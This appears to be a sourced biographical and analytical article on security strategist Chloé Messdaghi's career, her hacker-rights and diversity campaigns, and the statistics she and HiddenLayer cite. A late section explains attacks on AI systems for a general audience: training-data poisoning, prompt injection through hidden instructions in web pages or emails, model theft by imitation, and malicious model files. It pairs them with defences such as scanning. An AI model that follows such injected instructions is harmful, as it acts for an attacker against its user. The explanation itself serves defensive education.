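# Chloé Messdaghi: career in cybersecurity and AI security

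## Education, entry into security and strategy roles, 2008 to 2023

Chloé Messdaghi is an American security strategist and advocate who entered cybersecurity in 2017, after humanitarian work and consulting. By October 2023 she was working on the security of AI systems. Her degrees are in international relations and politics, and her security jobs have mostly been in marketing, community work and strategy, so her career is an example of how someone without an engineering background can come to advise on AI. *Chloe Messdaghi*, a speaker page from ISC2, the professional association for security workers, lists her later occupation as founder and principal consultant of SustainCyber, with a focus on responsible AI.

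### Education and humanitarian work

*Chloé Messdaghi* (Freeze, 2020), a profile published by Cybersecurity Ventures, gives the fullest account of the early years. Freeze quotes only Messdaghi, so the profile is in effect her own account.

Messdaghi told Freeze that in sixth grade she wanted to be a hacker, and that her computer science teacher said this was for boys. She studied international relations at the University of California, Davis, focusing on cross-cultural communication and better ways of running humanitarian efforts, and finished her BA a year early, in 2008. Through UN Volunteers, she then helped an organisation in Cameroon that provided schooling and health care to orphaned children. After that she supervised and taught after-school classes for AmeriCorps, the American national service programme. She considered a career in humanitarian law, but a job at a corporate law firm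 put her off, and she went to the University of Edinburgh for a master's degree.

Sources give different names for her Edinburgh master's degree. Freeze calls it an M.S. in Political Research, while HiddenLayer (2024), the AI security company that announced her appointment in January of that year, calls it an MSc in Politics. A research degree in politics would fit both descriptions. Her speaker biography at USENIX, the computing association, lists a Master of Science from Edinburgh without naming the subject, along with executive education certificates from Wharton and Cornell.

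HiddenLayer also states that Messdaghi worked for the office of Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, but gives no job title or dates. Freeze does not mention the job. Schwarzenegger left office in January 2011, so she must have worked there while she was a student or soon after.

After her master's degree, Messdaghi worked for several organisations connected to UN Volunteers in Africa and Asia, usually on children's rights to education and health care. Back in the United States, she worked with special education pupils in Oakland elementary schools. She had also studied cognitive science, and she started a nonprofit that used storytelling to counter hidden biases. This was probably Drop Labels. *Chloe Messdaghi*, a speaker biography from the Las Vegas security conference BSidesLV, lists Drop Labels among the groups she founded.

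Messdaghi next worked in management consulting. In *Hacking Into Security #25*, a careers podcast, Burke introduces her as someone who started in marketing and moved into security in 2017, which seems to conflict with Freeze's account. The two accounts are compatible if the consulting was partly marketing work, and her first job in security was certainly a marketing job.

### Kenna Security and Bugcrowd

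By 2017, Messdaghi was tired of consulting. She told Freeze that moving from one client's project to the next left no time to build relationships, and that she missed working in an office. She applied for various jobs, and Kenna Security hired her as a marketing manager.

Kenna sold vulnerability management, which means finding the flaws in an organisation's systems that attackers could exploit, deciding which matter most and tracking the repairs. A large organisation may have thousands of these flaws, far more than its staff can repair at once. In the profile, Freeze reports little about Messdaghi's marketing duties at Kenna, but describes her surprise at how few women she saw in the office and a blog in which she interviewed women in the field, several of whom advised her to get out while she could.

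In April 2018, Messdaghi attended the RSA Conference, a large industry event in San Francisco, where she was one of a handful of women in a room of 200 to 300 people. She began to think about leaving the industry. A conference for women in security that June changed her mind, and she decided to stay for one more year. She drafted a talk on diversity and inclusion, which was accepted for a programme during the week in August when Las Vegas hosts BSides Las Vegas, Black Hat and DEF CON.

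The same trip led to her next job, at Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. Each client publishes a list of the systems that outsiders may test and the sums it will pay for reported flaws. When an ethical hacker reports a flaw, someone checks that it is real and new, and the client pays if it is. Hackett (2017), in *Fortune*, counted Bugcrowd among the top bug bounty startups in the world and dated its founding to 2012. Messdaghi had wanted to work close to hackers and had considered both Bugcrowd and its rival HackerOne. She said she chose Bugcrowd because it did not mind when she turned up at its events, while HackerOne would not let her into its own.

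Messdaghi started on Bugcrowd's product team. Jason Haddix, the company's vice president of trust and security, was then building a community for the security researchers, also called ethical hackers, who supplied its reports. Messdaghi offered him some ideas, and he moved her to his team as a researcher advocate and encouraged her to give talks on bug bounties as well as diversity. She sent proposals to a number of conferences. By her account, the team expected organisers to accept at most 10% of them, but organisers accepted about 90%. From January 2019 she was travelling constantly to give talks, and she soon began speaking about the legal position of ethical hackers too.

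BSidesLV's *Chloé Messdaghi* (2017), a profile on the website of that year's conference, describes her as a researcher advocate at Bugcrowd. On Freeze's chronology she did not join until after the August 2018 conferences, so she or the organisers probably edited the profile later, and it is not evidence that she started in 2017. Protect AI (2023), a press release from a later employer, describes her as a former consultant to several security companies, including Bugcrowd. Freeze describes an ordinary staff job on two successive teams, and the conference biographies match that account. The press release is weaker evidence because it summarises her whole career in one clause.

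### Point3 Security

Messdaghi met the team from Point3 Security in Las Vegas in the summer of 2019. The company sold game-based security training, which employers could use to find and develop talent. Its main product, ESCALATE, offered hundreds of practical challenges across more than twenty subjects, with over 2,000 hours of material. It also provided on-call instructors and a chat room for users who got stuck.

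Messdaghi brought Point3's founder, Evan Dornbush, a plan for a worldwide capture the flag (CTF) contest for women. In a CTF, players solve hacking puzzles to find hidden strings of text, called flags, which prove that they have broken into the right place. Point3 agreed to run the contest with her and, while they were working on it, offered her a job as vice president of strategy.

The first contest is the best-documented piece of work from these years because Crawley watched it and interviewed both Messdaghi and the winner for *Women Unite Over CTF* (2020). The organisers hid the flags inside ESCALATE, and most of the challenges were in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions without seeing its source code. Many newcomers had never used a virtual machine, a simulated computer for experimenting safely, so a Point3 colleague led them through a practice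 exercise. Several first-time players reached the leaderboard, and six people tied for third place.

Messdaghi put attendance at a thousand, but that is the number who registered, and Crawley does not report how many played. The winner, Jaime Lightfoot, complained mildly of very long loading times and attributed them to the number of women playing, which offers some indirect support for Messdaghi's figure. Lightfoot had recently moved into security work and thought CTFs were a large part of the reason. However, she had been playing in them since the previous summer and had changed jobs about a month before this contest, so her experience is evidence of the value of CTFs in general more than of Messdaghi's contest. Point3 and Messdaghi held another round in San Francisco in February 2020, during that year's RSA Conference.

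Apart from the contests, Messdaghi gave talks on why games help people learn security. One of them, "Hacker Hippocampus", covered how the brain processes games and threats. Freeze's profile contains little about company strategy on products, prices or markets. Her job seems to have been a mixture of outreach and public speaking, and during the same period she was founding groups for women and for hackers' rights.

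### Consulting and Cybrary

It is unclear when Messdaghi left Point3. InfoQ's *Chloé Messdaghi* (2021), a contributor profile that the software publisher created on 4 October 2021, lists no employer and describes her as someone who accelerates startups, which suggests that she was working for herself by then. In an undated episode of the podcast Sources and Sinks, Vickie Li of the security company ShiftLeft interviewed her about consulting on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters in the cybersecurity industry. ESG covers how a company treats the environment and people, and how well it runs itself. Li asked about diversity and the environmental footprint of security work.

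Messdaghi's employment history also lists her as founder and principal of Impactive Consulting, without dates or clients. The ESG work may well have run through this firm, but that is a guess.

Messdaghi's next job is much better documented. She became chief impact officer at Cybrary, a company that sells online security training, around May 2022. Dallaway, in *#RSAC*, interviewed her for *Infosecurity Magazine* at the RSA Conference three weeks after she took the role, and Cybrary's podcast page *Prioritizing Diversity in Cybersecurity with Chloé Messdaghi* (2022), dated 8 June, describes the role as new. The podcast page calls her Head of Impact, but Dallaway calls her chief impact officer, as does Aitoro (2022) in *Cybrary’s Chloé Messdaghi*, a profile for the trade publication SC Media.

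Messdaghi joked to Dallaway that she had "stalked" her way into the job. She wanted it because Cybrary aimed to make training affordable to anyone, and because she saw training as a remedy for burnout. She reasoned that people burn out when managers give them work they do not know how to do or add a colleague's work to their own, so a better-trained team should burn out less. This is plausible for unfamiliar work but less so for extra work, since skilled people can also have too much to do. In the same interview, Messdaghi named other remedies, including remote work and managers who listen. Neither Dallaway nor Aitoro describes what a chief impact officer did from day to day, but Aitoro reports that Messdaghi was still advising a number of security teams on their incident response plans, which set out who does what when an attack succeeds.

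### Protect AI

A Protect AI press release from October 2023 names Messdaghi as the Seattle company's Head of Threat Research, and the notice for an episode of the podcast 2 Cyber Chicks gives her the same title. HiddenLayer's announcement of January 2024 mentions her earlier experience in "security for AI" (protecting AI models, their data and their software from attack) but does not name the employer, which was almost certainly Protect AI. The two companies sold to the same market, which may be why HiddenLayer left the name out.

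Protect AI's product at the time, AI Radar, created a bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a client's machine learning system. The idea is that a company cannot protect a model without knowing what went into it. The software also looked for vulnerabilities and for threats that might leak data or passwords.

The press release announced a talk that Messdaghi was to give on 12 October with Dan McInerney, the company's lead AI threat researcher, at BlueHat, Microsoft's invitation-only security conference in Redmond. The talk, "AI Security: Like Hacking in the 90's", was about bug bounty hunting in AI systems, covering where such systems are open to attack, what kinds of flaws they have, and which tools help to find them. The subject was close to Messdaghi's work at Bugcrowd, except that the bug bounties were now for AI systems. Protect AI's descriptions of the two speakers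 suggest how they divided the work. It credited McInerney with fifteen years of attacking systems for clients and with eight previously unknown vulnerabilities in AI tools, and Messdaghi with public speaking, research and press commentary. Unless she began earlier than any dated page shows, she worked in security for AI for only part of 2023 and perhaps the first weeks of 2024 before HiddenLayer hired her.

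### Honours and the "ten years"

Messdaghi's biographies usually mention awards, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best supported is her selection as one of the "power players" in SC Media's 2022 Women in IT Security programme. CyberRisk Alliance, which owns SC Media, published the criteria in *2022 Women in Information Security Recognition Program Open for Nominations* (2022) and the results in *2022 Women in IT Security Honorees Unveiled by SC Media* (2022). Peers and colleagues nominated candidates, and SC Media's editors chose twenty women working in North America, with guidance from a panel that included earlier honourees. Power players were women who had reached positions of influence "through market engagement and commitment", so the honour recognises standing in the industry rather than technical skill. Aitoro led the selection and also wrote the admiring profile that accompanied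 it. The editors already knew Messdaghi, whose SC Media contributor biography, *Chloé Messdaghi*, dates from her time at Point3.

The earliest dated mention of Messdaghi's place on *Business Insider*'s list of fifty power players in cybersecurity is in InfoQ's October 2021 profile, which suggests that the list dates from that year or earlier, unless the profile was revised later. USENIX, Protect AI and HiddenLayer also mention the listing, but give no year or basis for selection. These sources are all biographical or promotional, but they are consistent over several years, so the listing is probably real. The only source for her Cybersecurity Woman of the Year and Cybersecurity Advocate of the Year awards is HiddenLayer's announcement, which gives no awarding body or date, so both are best treated as the company's claims.

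The biographies are least reliable on length of experience. USENIX says Messdaghi has provided solutions to organisations, products and people for over ten years, which is fair if one counts her consulting and humanitarian work before 2017. ITSPmagazine's *Chloé Messdaghi*, a contributor page at a security media outlet, extends the same ten years to cover advising organisations and making security teams more resilient. Aitoro went further and credited her with roughly a decade in the security field itself. The incident response work that Aitoro mentions gives the advisory claim some support. But none of her recorded posts up to 2023 was that of a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security; she worked for companies that sell to CISOs. Counting from her start at Kenna, she had been in the field for about five years when Aitoro wrote,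 and for at most seven when she joined HiddenLayer.

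## Campaigns for ethical hackers and for a wider security workforce

Alongside her jobs, Messdaghi campaigned for ethical hackers and a wider security workforce. She argued that anti-hacking laws from the 1980s scare off people who would otherwise report flaws, and that security employers drive women away and end up with weaker teams. Both arguments have some merit, but she often uses numbers to claim more than the evidence supports.

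### How the law can reach a well-meaning tester

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed a narrow version in 1984 and substantially amended it in 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, traces the Act partly to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager stumbles into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. By one account, President Reagan watched the film and asked his advisers whether the plot was possible. The Act now covers seven kinds of conduct, including fraud, damage and extortion, and allows lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

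The part of the Act that worries testers makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The digital rights group EFF complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the law does not define these terms. Suppose a customer of an online shop notices her order number in the web address. She changes one digit, and a stranger's order appears. She tries two more numbers to make sure, then emails the shop. She has deliberately obtained information from the shop's computer without its explicit permission, and her email gives the shop her name and a written account of what she did. The shop's lawyers can argue that she committed the offence, because this part of the Act does not require intent to do harm.

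Companies sometimes threaten to sue researchers who report bugs, as the drone maker DJI did in a case Messdaghi cites in *We Deserve Rights*. *Bugs in the System*, a primer by Wilson and Schulman from the Open Technology Institute, lists the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act alongside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as laws that arguably penalise routine security research.

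In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation lists the systems that outsiders may test, the methods they may use and an address for reports. Anyone who keeps to those limits has permission, so their access is no longer "without authorization". A safe harbour clause adds a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. In *Fixing the Internet's Auto-Immune Problem*, a talk she gave while at Bugcrowd, Messdaghi (2019) called for "bilateral" safe harbour, which would give testers explicit legal protection while letting the organisation define good faith and keep its remedies against everyone else. According to the abstract, most programmes that lacked such wording had left it out without realising this was a problem. The talk promoted disclose.io, a project to write standard legal text that any organisation could copy.

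This protection covers only the organisation that makes the promise, so a tester who strays into a supplier's system is not protected. The promise does not bind prosecutors either, although they would struggle to build a case on access that the owner had invited. Few large companies had made the promise. According to *The 2020 Hacker Report*, from the bug bounty company HackerOne, 93% of the Forbes 2000 had no easy way for outsiders to report a flaw. HackerOne sells a service for receiving such reports, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, as Messdaghi's employer did when she gave the talk.

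### What Hacking is NOT a Crime asks for

Hacking is NOT a Crime began as a sticker slogan. According to IT Pro's *Does cyber security’s public image need a makeover?*, Bryan McAninch, a veteran security worker, adapted it from the "Skateboarding is NOT a Crime" stickers of his youth. He took 500 stickers to the DEF CON conference in 2018 and 5,000 the next year. IT Pro's account does not mention Messdaghi, and Robert Vamosi, who interviewed McAninch for Security Boulevard's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* (2022), calls him the founder. But Glassner (2021), in *Hacking Is Not A Crime, Or Is It?*, credits both McAninch and Messdaghi with founding the nonprofit. Probably McAninch had the slogan first and Messdaghi joined him when it became an organisation, around 2020.

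The group wants organisations to adopt disclosure policies and legislators to update the hacking laws. It also wants journalists to write "attacker" or "threat actor" instead of "hacker" when they mean a criminal. Glassner describes a plan to raise public awareness first and then pursue legislation. IT Pro reported that the group had 109 volunteer advocates in 21 countries by mid-2021. In May 2022 Vamosi asked McAninch what the group had done beyond stickers and new words. McAninch mentioned approaches to the media, conversations with digital rights groups and plans for local chapters, but did not mention a bill.

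It is less clear how much hacking the group wants to make legal. In its profile on Sticker Mule, the site that printed the stickers, the group demands "the decriminalization of hacking", which goes well beyond safe harbour for people who follow a company's rules. McAninch told Vamosi that the group rejects anything unethical and concentrates on acts that are ethical but illegal. He put whistleblowers in that category and said he was a fan of Edward Snowden. Messdaghi drew a different line, telling Innovating Canada that hackers and attackers have the same skills but that hackers "respect boundaries". A legislator could write her version into law fairly easily by protecting testers who stay within published limits, while McAninch's would require a court to decide whether a break-in was ethical.

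The slogan blurs this difference. Tech Policy Press' *Not A Crime*, by a lawyer who defends security researchers against CFAA claims, describes the slogan as a way to stress that hacking is righteous or at least harmless, and argues that it contains a contradiction. McAninch had heard a simpler objection, that some hacking is plainly a crime under the CFAA, so the slogan ought to say "should not be". He agreed with the sentiment but kept the wording because it was better marketing.

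Messdaghi also told Innovating Canada that most of the legislation dates from the 1980s and "hasn't been touched since". That is wrong about the CFAA, which Congress has amended several times since 1986, including in 2001 and 2008. Her complaint is stronger if it is about the Act's vague central terms, which those amendments did not fix.

### Where the 60 percent came from

Messdaghi told Freeze in 2020 that about 60% of ethical hackers do not report a vulnerability because they fear prosecution. The abstract of her talk *Hackers Don’t Wear Black Hoodies, They Wear Capes*, on Bugcrowd's website, contains the same claim. The abstract of her RSA Conference talk *Hackers’ Rights* also gives the figure as 60% but lists three causes: outdated legislation, press coverage and companies' misdirected policies. The notice for her SnykCon talk *Hackers don’t wear hoodies, they wear capes* repeats those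 causes almost word for word but gives the share as one in four. The June 2021 notice for her *We Deserve Rights* also gives one in four. None of these abstracts cites a survey.

The most likely source of the 60% figure is *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a report by a working group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened in 2015. The group surveyed 414 security researchers. When asked which reasons for hesitation came to mind as they considered reporting a flaw, with multiple answers allowed, 60% selected the threat of legal action.

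That figure measures worry. In answer to a separate question about behaviour, 92% of the researchers said they usually disclosed flaws to the vendor or worked through a third party. Another 4% usually went public, and 4% usually told nobody. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier "per se", though it might change how people chose to disclose. The figure of 4% for those who told nobody is probably too low as an estimate of silence, because it leaves out anyone who reports most flaws but once kept quiet about one. The group also recruited through social media and personal networks, and expected its respondents to know more about disclosure than most. Even a generous correction for these problems would leave the estimate below 60%.

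HackerOne's 2020 report is another possible source, and a better match for the later figure. HackerOne surveyed over 3,150 people who had each reported at least one valid flaw on its platform. Nearly two-thirds had found a bug and not reported it, and 38% cited "threatening legal language" on the organisation's website as the reason. If the 38% is a share of that group, then about a quarter of all respondents had withheld a report for legal reasons, which would match Messdaghi's one in four.

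HackerOne had published a one-in-four figure before, however. Dissent (2018), in *25 per cent of hackers don’t report bugs*, relayed its survey of 1,698 hackers, in which almost 25% had failed to report a flaw because the company had no channel for reports. If this was Messdaghi's source, the figure supports her case for disclosure policies but is not evidence of fear. *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) also lists practical obstacles. Half of the hackers had left a bug undisclosed. Some 27% had kept quiet because the company had been unresponsive or difficult, 27% because there was no channel and 19% because there was no bounty.

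A more recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), suggests that the threats themselves are common. It covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists in December 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat. Of all respondents who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work. Still, 44% of the whole sample said fear had influenced their research or reporting, and some had dropped a line of work altogether. The sample is small, and the 52% may be too high because people who have received threats are more likely to answer such a survey.

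Together, the surveys support a weaker claim than Messdaghi's. Most researchers worry about legal action, and perhaps a quarter of bug bounty hunters have at least once decided not to report a flaw because of this worry.

### What has changed in the law

In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* explains that the Court held, by six votes to three, that a police officer did not violate the Act when he searched a law-enforcement database for an improper purpose, because his job gave him access to it. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Under this test, a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system, and their reasons for entering do not matter.

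This helps a tester who has an account and breaks a rule about what to use it for. It helps much less if the tester bypasses a login page, since the page was there to block access. The customer who changed a digit in a web address falls somewhere in between, because no password stopped her but the shop never meant her to see the page. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not say how a person must get around a barrier to break the law.

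In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make that type of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring any CFAA charge.

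The policy would probably protect the customer from federal charges, but the shop could still sue her. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy does not affect civil liability. A later administration could also withdraw it without going to Congress. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #137 Ethical Hacking for a Safer Internet* lists the United States, Germany and France as countries that rely on prosecutors' discretion, and Poland as a rare country whose statutes explicitly protect ethical hackers. In August 2025 EFF welcomed the court rulings and the changes in federal policy but still wanted Congress to fix the Act. On Messdaghi's central demand, testers are now considerably safer in practice, but very little new law has been passed.

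People who test AI models without an invitation have less legal protection. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research covers work on a security flaw or vulnerability. Tricking a chatbot into revealing another user's data clearly fits, but checking whether it gives racist answers or helps with weapons may not, because nobody has broken into anything. *Van Buren* offers some reassurance to testers who use an ordinary account, though the company can still close the account or sue for breach of its terms. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *What We Do* lists a better legal environment for AI red teaming among the goals of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, along with bug bounties and good-faith research.

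### Women in the security workforce

Messdaghi dates her second campaign to the RSA Conference of April 2018. She told Freeze that she saw a queue outside the men's toilets and nobody in the women's. That evening, she said, she realised that the discrimination other women had described to her was happening to her too. After the women's conference that June, she stayed up all night listing what women in security needed, including an organisation, a community for women hackers and a worldwide capture the flag contest. Within about a year she had helped to start all three.

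Messdaghi founded Women of Security (WoSEC) with Tanya Janca and Donna Hogan at the end of 2018. Janca, then a cloud advocate at Microsoft, had the idea of local chapters where women could meet. The group promised never to charge membership fees and had more than 30 chapters by August 2020, with Messdaghi as president. In May 2019 Messdaghi started Women Hackerz, a private online community. Some members had used male aliases for safety, and some could not tell their parents or husbands that they were hackers. She later renamed the community WeAreHackerz because she was concerned that trans people lacked support.

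Messdaghi ran the contest, Women Unite Over CTF, with Point3 and help from four other groups, including Women's Society of Cyberjutsu and WiCyS. We Open Tech, which she co-founded, supports people of marginalised genders in reaching any position in security and technology. According to USENIX, she also helped to run the Open Tech Pledge, which aimed to get more marginalised people into leadership. The numbers of chapters and registrations measure interest, but not how many women found jobs or stayed in the field as a result.

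Statistics on women's share of the workforce are also hard to compare over time, because the definition of the workforce has changed. In Freeze's profile, Messdaghi recalls her alarm at learning that only 11% of the security workforce were women, and a note in brackets updates this to 20%, nearly double the figure from three years earlier. ISC2 reported 11% in 2017 and 24% in 2018, but in between it had widened its definition to include IT staff who spend at least a quarter of their time on security. If 11 out of 100 specialists are women, and a survey adds 100 IT staff of whom 37 are women, the share rises to 24% without anyone hiring a woman. ISC2's later estimates have mostly stayed between a fifth and a quarter, so there is little sign of rapid growth under a constant definition.

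Bug bounty hunters are yet another population. Messdaghi founded Women Hackerz after Bugcrowd reported that under 4% of hackers identified as women. HackerOne's 2020 figure was 10%, but it included non-binary people and covered only HackerOne's community.

Messdaghi's argument also combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that discrimination makes women leave, which she supports with interviews for her blog. The interviews show that the problem exists but not how large it is. Measuring it would require comparing how often men and women in similar jobs leave, and why.

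The other claim is that a team of people with similar backgrounds will miss things, which makes a company "really vulnerable". This is plausible, especially for products used by people with very different lives, but Messdaghi offered Freeze no comparison of how mixed and uniform teams perform. Her case doesn't depend on the claim, because discrimination is unfair whatever its effect on security, and an industry that complains of a staff shortage has good reason not to put people off. A spokesperson for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told IT Pro that stereotyping can stop people from applying for security jobs, so both of Messdaghi's campaigns have reason to challenge the stock-photo image of a hacker in a hood.

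### Burnout

Messdaghi began speaking about burnout around 2020 and, according to InfoQ (2021), discussed it at that year's Diana Initiative, a conference for women in security. She blamed overwork, which she also stressed at Cybrary, and unpredictable hours. She told Innovating Canada that the industry runs around the clock and nobody knows when the next call will come.

These conditions wear out men as well as women, which complicates the argument about retention. If women do leave security more often, the reason may be discrimination, but it may also be unpredictable hours, which are hardest on people with children or relatives to look after. Groups like WoSEC can make women feel less alone at work, but sharing the night calls depends on employers hiring enough people.

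## Work on AI security at HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer announced Messdaghi's appointment as Head of Threat Intelligence on 30 January 2024. The company sells software that protects other companies' AI models. Security and machine learning specialists founded it in March 2022, and it is based in Austin, Texas. Its two main products in 2024 were Model Scanner, which examined a model's files before deployment, and Machine Learning Detection and Response, which monitored running models for signs of attack. The company advertised that its platform did not need access to a client's raw data or algorithms, which clients often want to protect.

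By March 2026, HiddenLayer's platform could also find and list the AI systems a client was using and run simulated attacks on them. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports that the company will spend part of its new funding on protecting AI coding agents.

### What the job involved

HiddenLayer gave Messdaghi three tasks: sharing the latest research, building links between machine learning developers and security staff, and "driving growth of the Security for AI category through education". This is rather different from what threat intelligence staff usually do, which is to analyse malicious software, work out which group is behind a series of attacks and tell defenders what to look for. Chris Sestito, the chief executive, said he was thrilled to have her drive growth for both the company and the category. The education was partly sales work,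 because a company in a new market has to convince customers that they have a problem before it can sell them a solution.

The links between developers and security staff also had a practical purpose, because data scientists often choose and download models themselves. Security staff would be better at spotting a suspicious file but may not know about the download. Messdaghi had done similar work at Bugcrowd, where she was an intermediary between the company and the hackers who supplied its reports.

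People other than Messdaghi produced HiddenLayer's technical findings. A conference page from OWASP (2024), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, describes Tom Bonner as the vice president in charge of the team investigating new attacks on AI, and Marta Janus as a principal researcher who had spent over a decade at antivirus companies. Eoin Wickens's title, Director of Threat Intelligence, is almost the same as Messdaghi's was, but SANS Institute's *Eoin Wickens* lists malware reverse engineering among his specialities. Wickens and Janus also appear on HiddenLayer's research page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*.

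Messdaghi's talks were introductory. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, in its brief summaries of talks from that August's Las Vegas conferences, described hers as "a 101 security for AI basics talk". BSidesLV's 2024 speaker page presents her as a public speaker and a source for journalists. Her job was closer to that of a public educator than to the analyst role her title suggests, so it is fairer to judge her work by how accurately she explained the subject than by whether she discovered anything.

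### How attacks on AI differ from ordinary intrusions

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker gets into a system through a software flaw or a stolen password, and the defender can then fix the flaw or change the password. An AI model is harder to defend in this way because it learns its behaviour from data instead of having it programmed line by line. An attacker may be able to change what a model does, or copy it, without breaking into anything.

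The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks partly by when they happen in a system's life and partly by what the attacker wants. Attacks can begin as early as training. If a bank trains a fraud detector on past transactions, someone who can slip false examples into the records may teach it to ignore a certain kind of fraud. This attack, called data poisoning, is hard to notice because the finished model can work normally on everything else, and hard to repair because the bank may have to find the false examples and retrain the model.

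Once a model is running, an attacker can give it misleading inputs. A few changes to an image, too small for a person to see, can make a model mistake one object for another. Attacks on chatbots often use text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The usual filters against malicious input look for known patterns of code, so they miss instructions written in plain English.

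An attacker, such as a competitor, can also steal a model by sending it many questions and training a second model to imitate its answers. Each question looks like ordinary use, so the owner has to notice the pattern across them.

Pearcy (2024), writing for HiddenLayer, lists three major types of attack: attacks on a model's algorithms, attacks on the restrictions of generative systems, and supply chain attacks. Supply chain attacks are the closest to a conventional intrusion, because the attacker tampers with something the victim will later bring in from outside, such as a model file.

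Suppose a data scientist at an insurer downloads a free model from a public website to sort incoming letters by subject. Most of the file is numbers learned in training, but some file formats can also store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. If a stranger has added their own instruction, it runs too, with the data scientist's access, which may include access to customers' letters. The model may still sort the letters perfectly, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

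The insurer can catch this by scanning the file before anyone loads it. A scanner reads the stored instructions without running them and flags any that a model doesn't need, such as one that opens a network connection. The insurer can also require a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions. It should also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher listed, although a match proves only that nobody has altered the file since then. None of these checks would detect poisoned training data, because the harm is in the numbers themselves.

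Pearcy (2025) reports in *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025* that 97% of the IT leaders in a HiddenLayer survey used models from public repositories, but only 49% scanned them before use. HiddenLayer sells a scanner, so it has an interest in this finding, but scanning models before use is still sound advice.

### The AI Threat Landscape Reports

HiddenLayer published its first AI Threat Landscape Report on 6 March 2024, five weeks after announcing Messdaghi's appointment. The survey behind it was probably under way before she arrived, and the press release quotes only Sestito. Her job was more likely to publicise the results than to design the questions.

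HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 leaders in IT security and data science. Of these, 98% considered at least some of their AI models crucial to their company's success, and 77% had identified a breach of their AI in the past year. Only 14% said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks (attempts to fool or manipulate a model).

If the 150 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 77% would be about 7 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 70% and 84%. The standard error is the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 150, or about 0.034, and the usual 95% margin is roughly twice that. This margin covers only random sampling error. HiddenLayer did not explain in its press release how it found the respondents, and people who already worry about attacks on AI may be more willing to answer a survey on the subject.

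A bigger problem is that the press release does not define "breach". A respondent could have counted a stolen model, malware in a downloaded file, or a customer who tricked a chatbot into saying something rude. A company that had only the chatbot incident would look the same in the results as one that had lost its customers' data.

Respondents also reported an average of 1,689 AI models in production. If each model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident in a year, about 82% of companies with that many models would have at least one. The 77% figure could therefore be accurate even if incidents were rare for any particular model. A few very large companies may have raised the average, but the same reasoning applies to any firm with hundreds of models.

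A rival survey, which the bug bounty company HackerOne commissioned in April 2024, produced a much lower figure. It polled 300 US IT and security professionals, and a third reported an incident, according to Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*. "Incident" is normally broader than "breach", so HackerOne's figure should have been the higher one. The gap is far too large to be chance, and probably arose because the two companies asked different kinds of people different questions. HackerOne sells AI red teaming, so it had no obvious reason to understate the danger.

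BetaNews and HiddenLayer repeated the figure without these doubts. BetaNews put it in a headline, *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024). HiddenLayer's download page, *AI Threat landscape Report 2024* (2024), left out the time limit and stated that 77% of companies "have already faced AI breaches".

In its second survey, from March 2025 (the press release carries the wrong year), HiddenLayer asked 250 IT leaders and found that 74% definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024, "up from 67%" the year before. But the company had announced 77% the year before, so 74% would be a fall. The most plausible explanation is that respondents could answer "definitely" or "probably", and that the original headline combined the two. Pearcy's article on the 2025 survey makes such a distinction, with 74% reporting a definite breach and 98% a likely one. If the original headline did combine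 the answers, about 15 of the 116 people whose companies it said had "identified" a breach only suspected one.

The rise from 67% to 74% is also weak evidence of a trend. With samples of 150 and 250, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a 7-point rise could easily be due to chance. If 98% of respondents think they have probably had a breach, their answers to that question hardly distinguish between companies.

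HiddenLayer (2026) again surveyed 250 people and reported that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. At most 69% can therefore have been sure that they had, which is below the previous year's 74%. Better-informed respondents may have become more willing to admit ignorance. The press release also contains a doubtful comparison, in which the share of organisations that see unapproved use of AI by staff as a problem rose from 61% in 2025 to 76%. The 2025 press release gave 72%, and 61% was the figure for 2024. Unless the company changed the question, the rise in the last year was 4 points, not 15. The sample size is also uncertain, because the report's web page, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions research from more than 500 security professionals.

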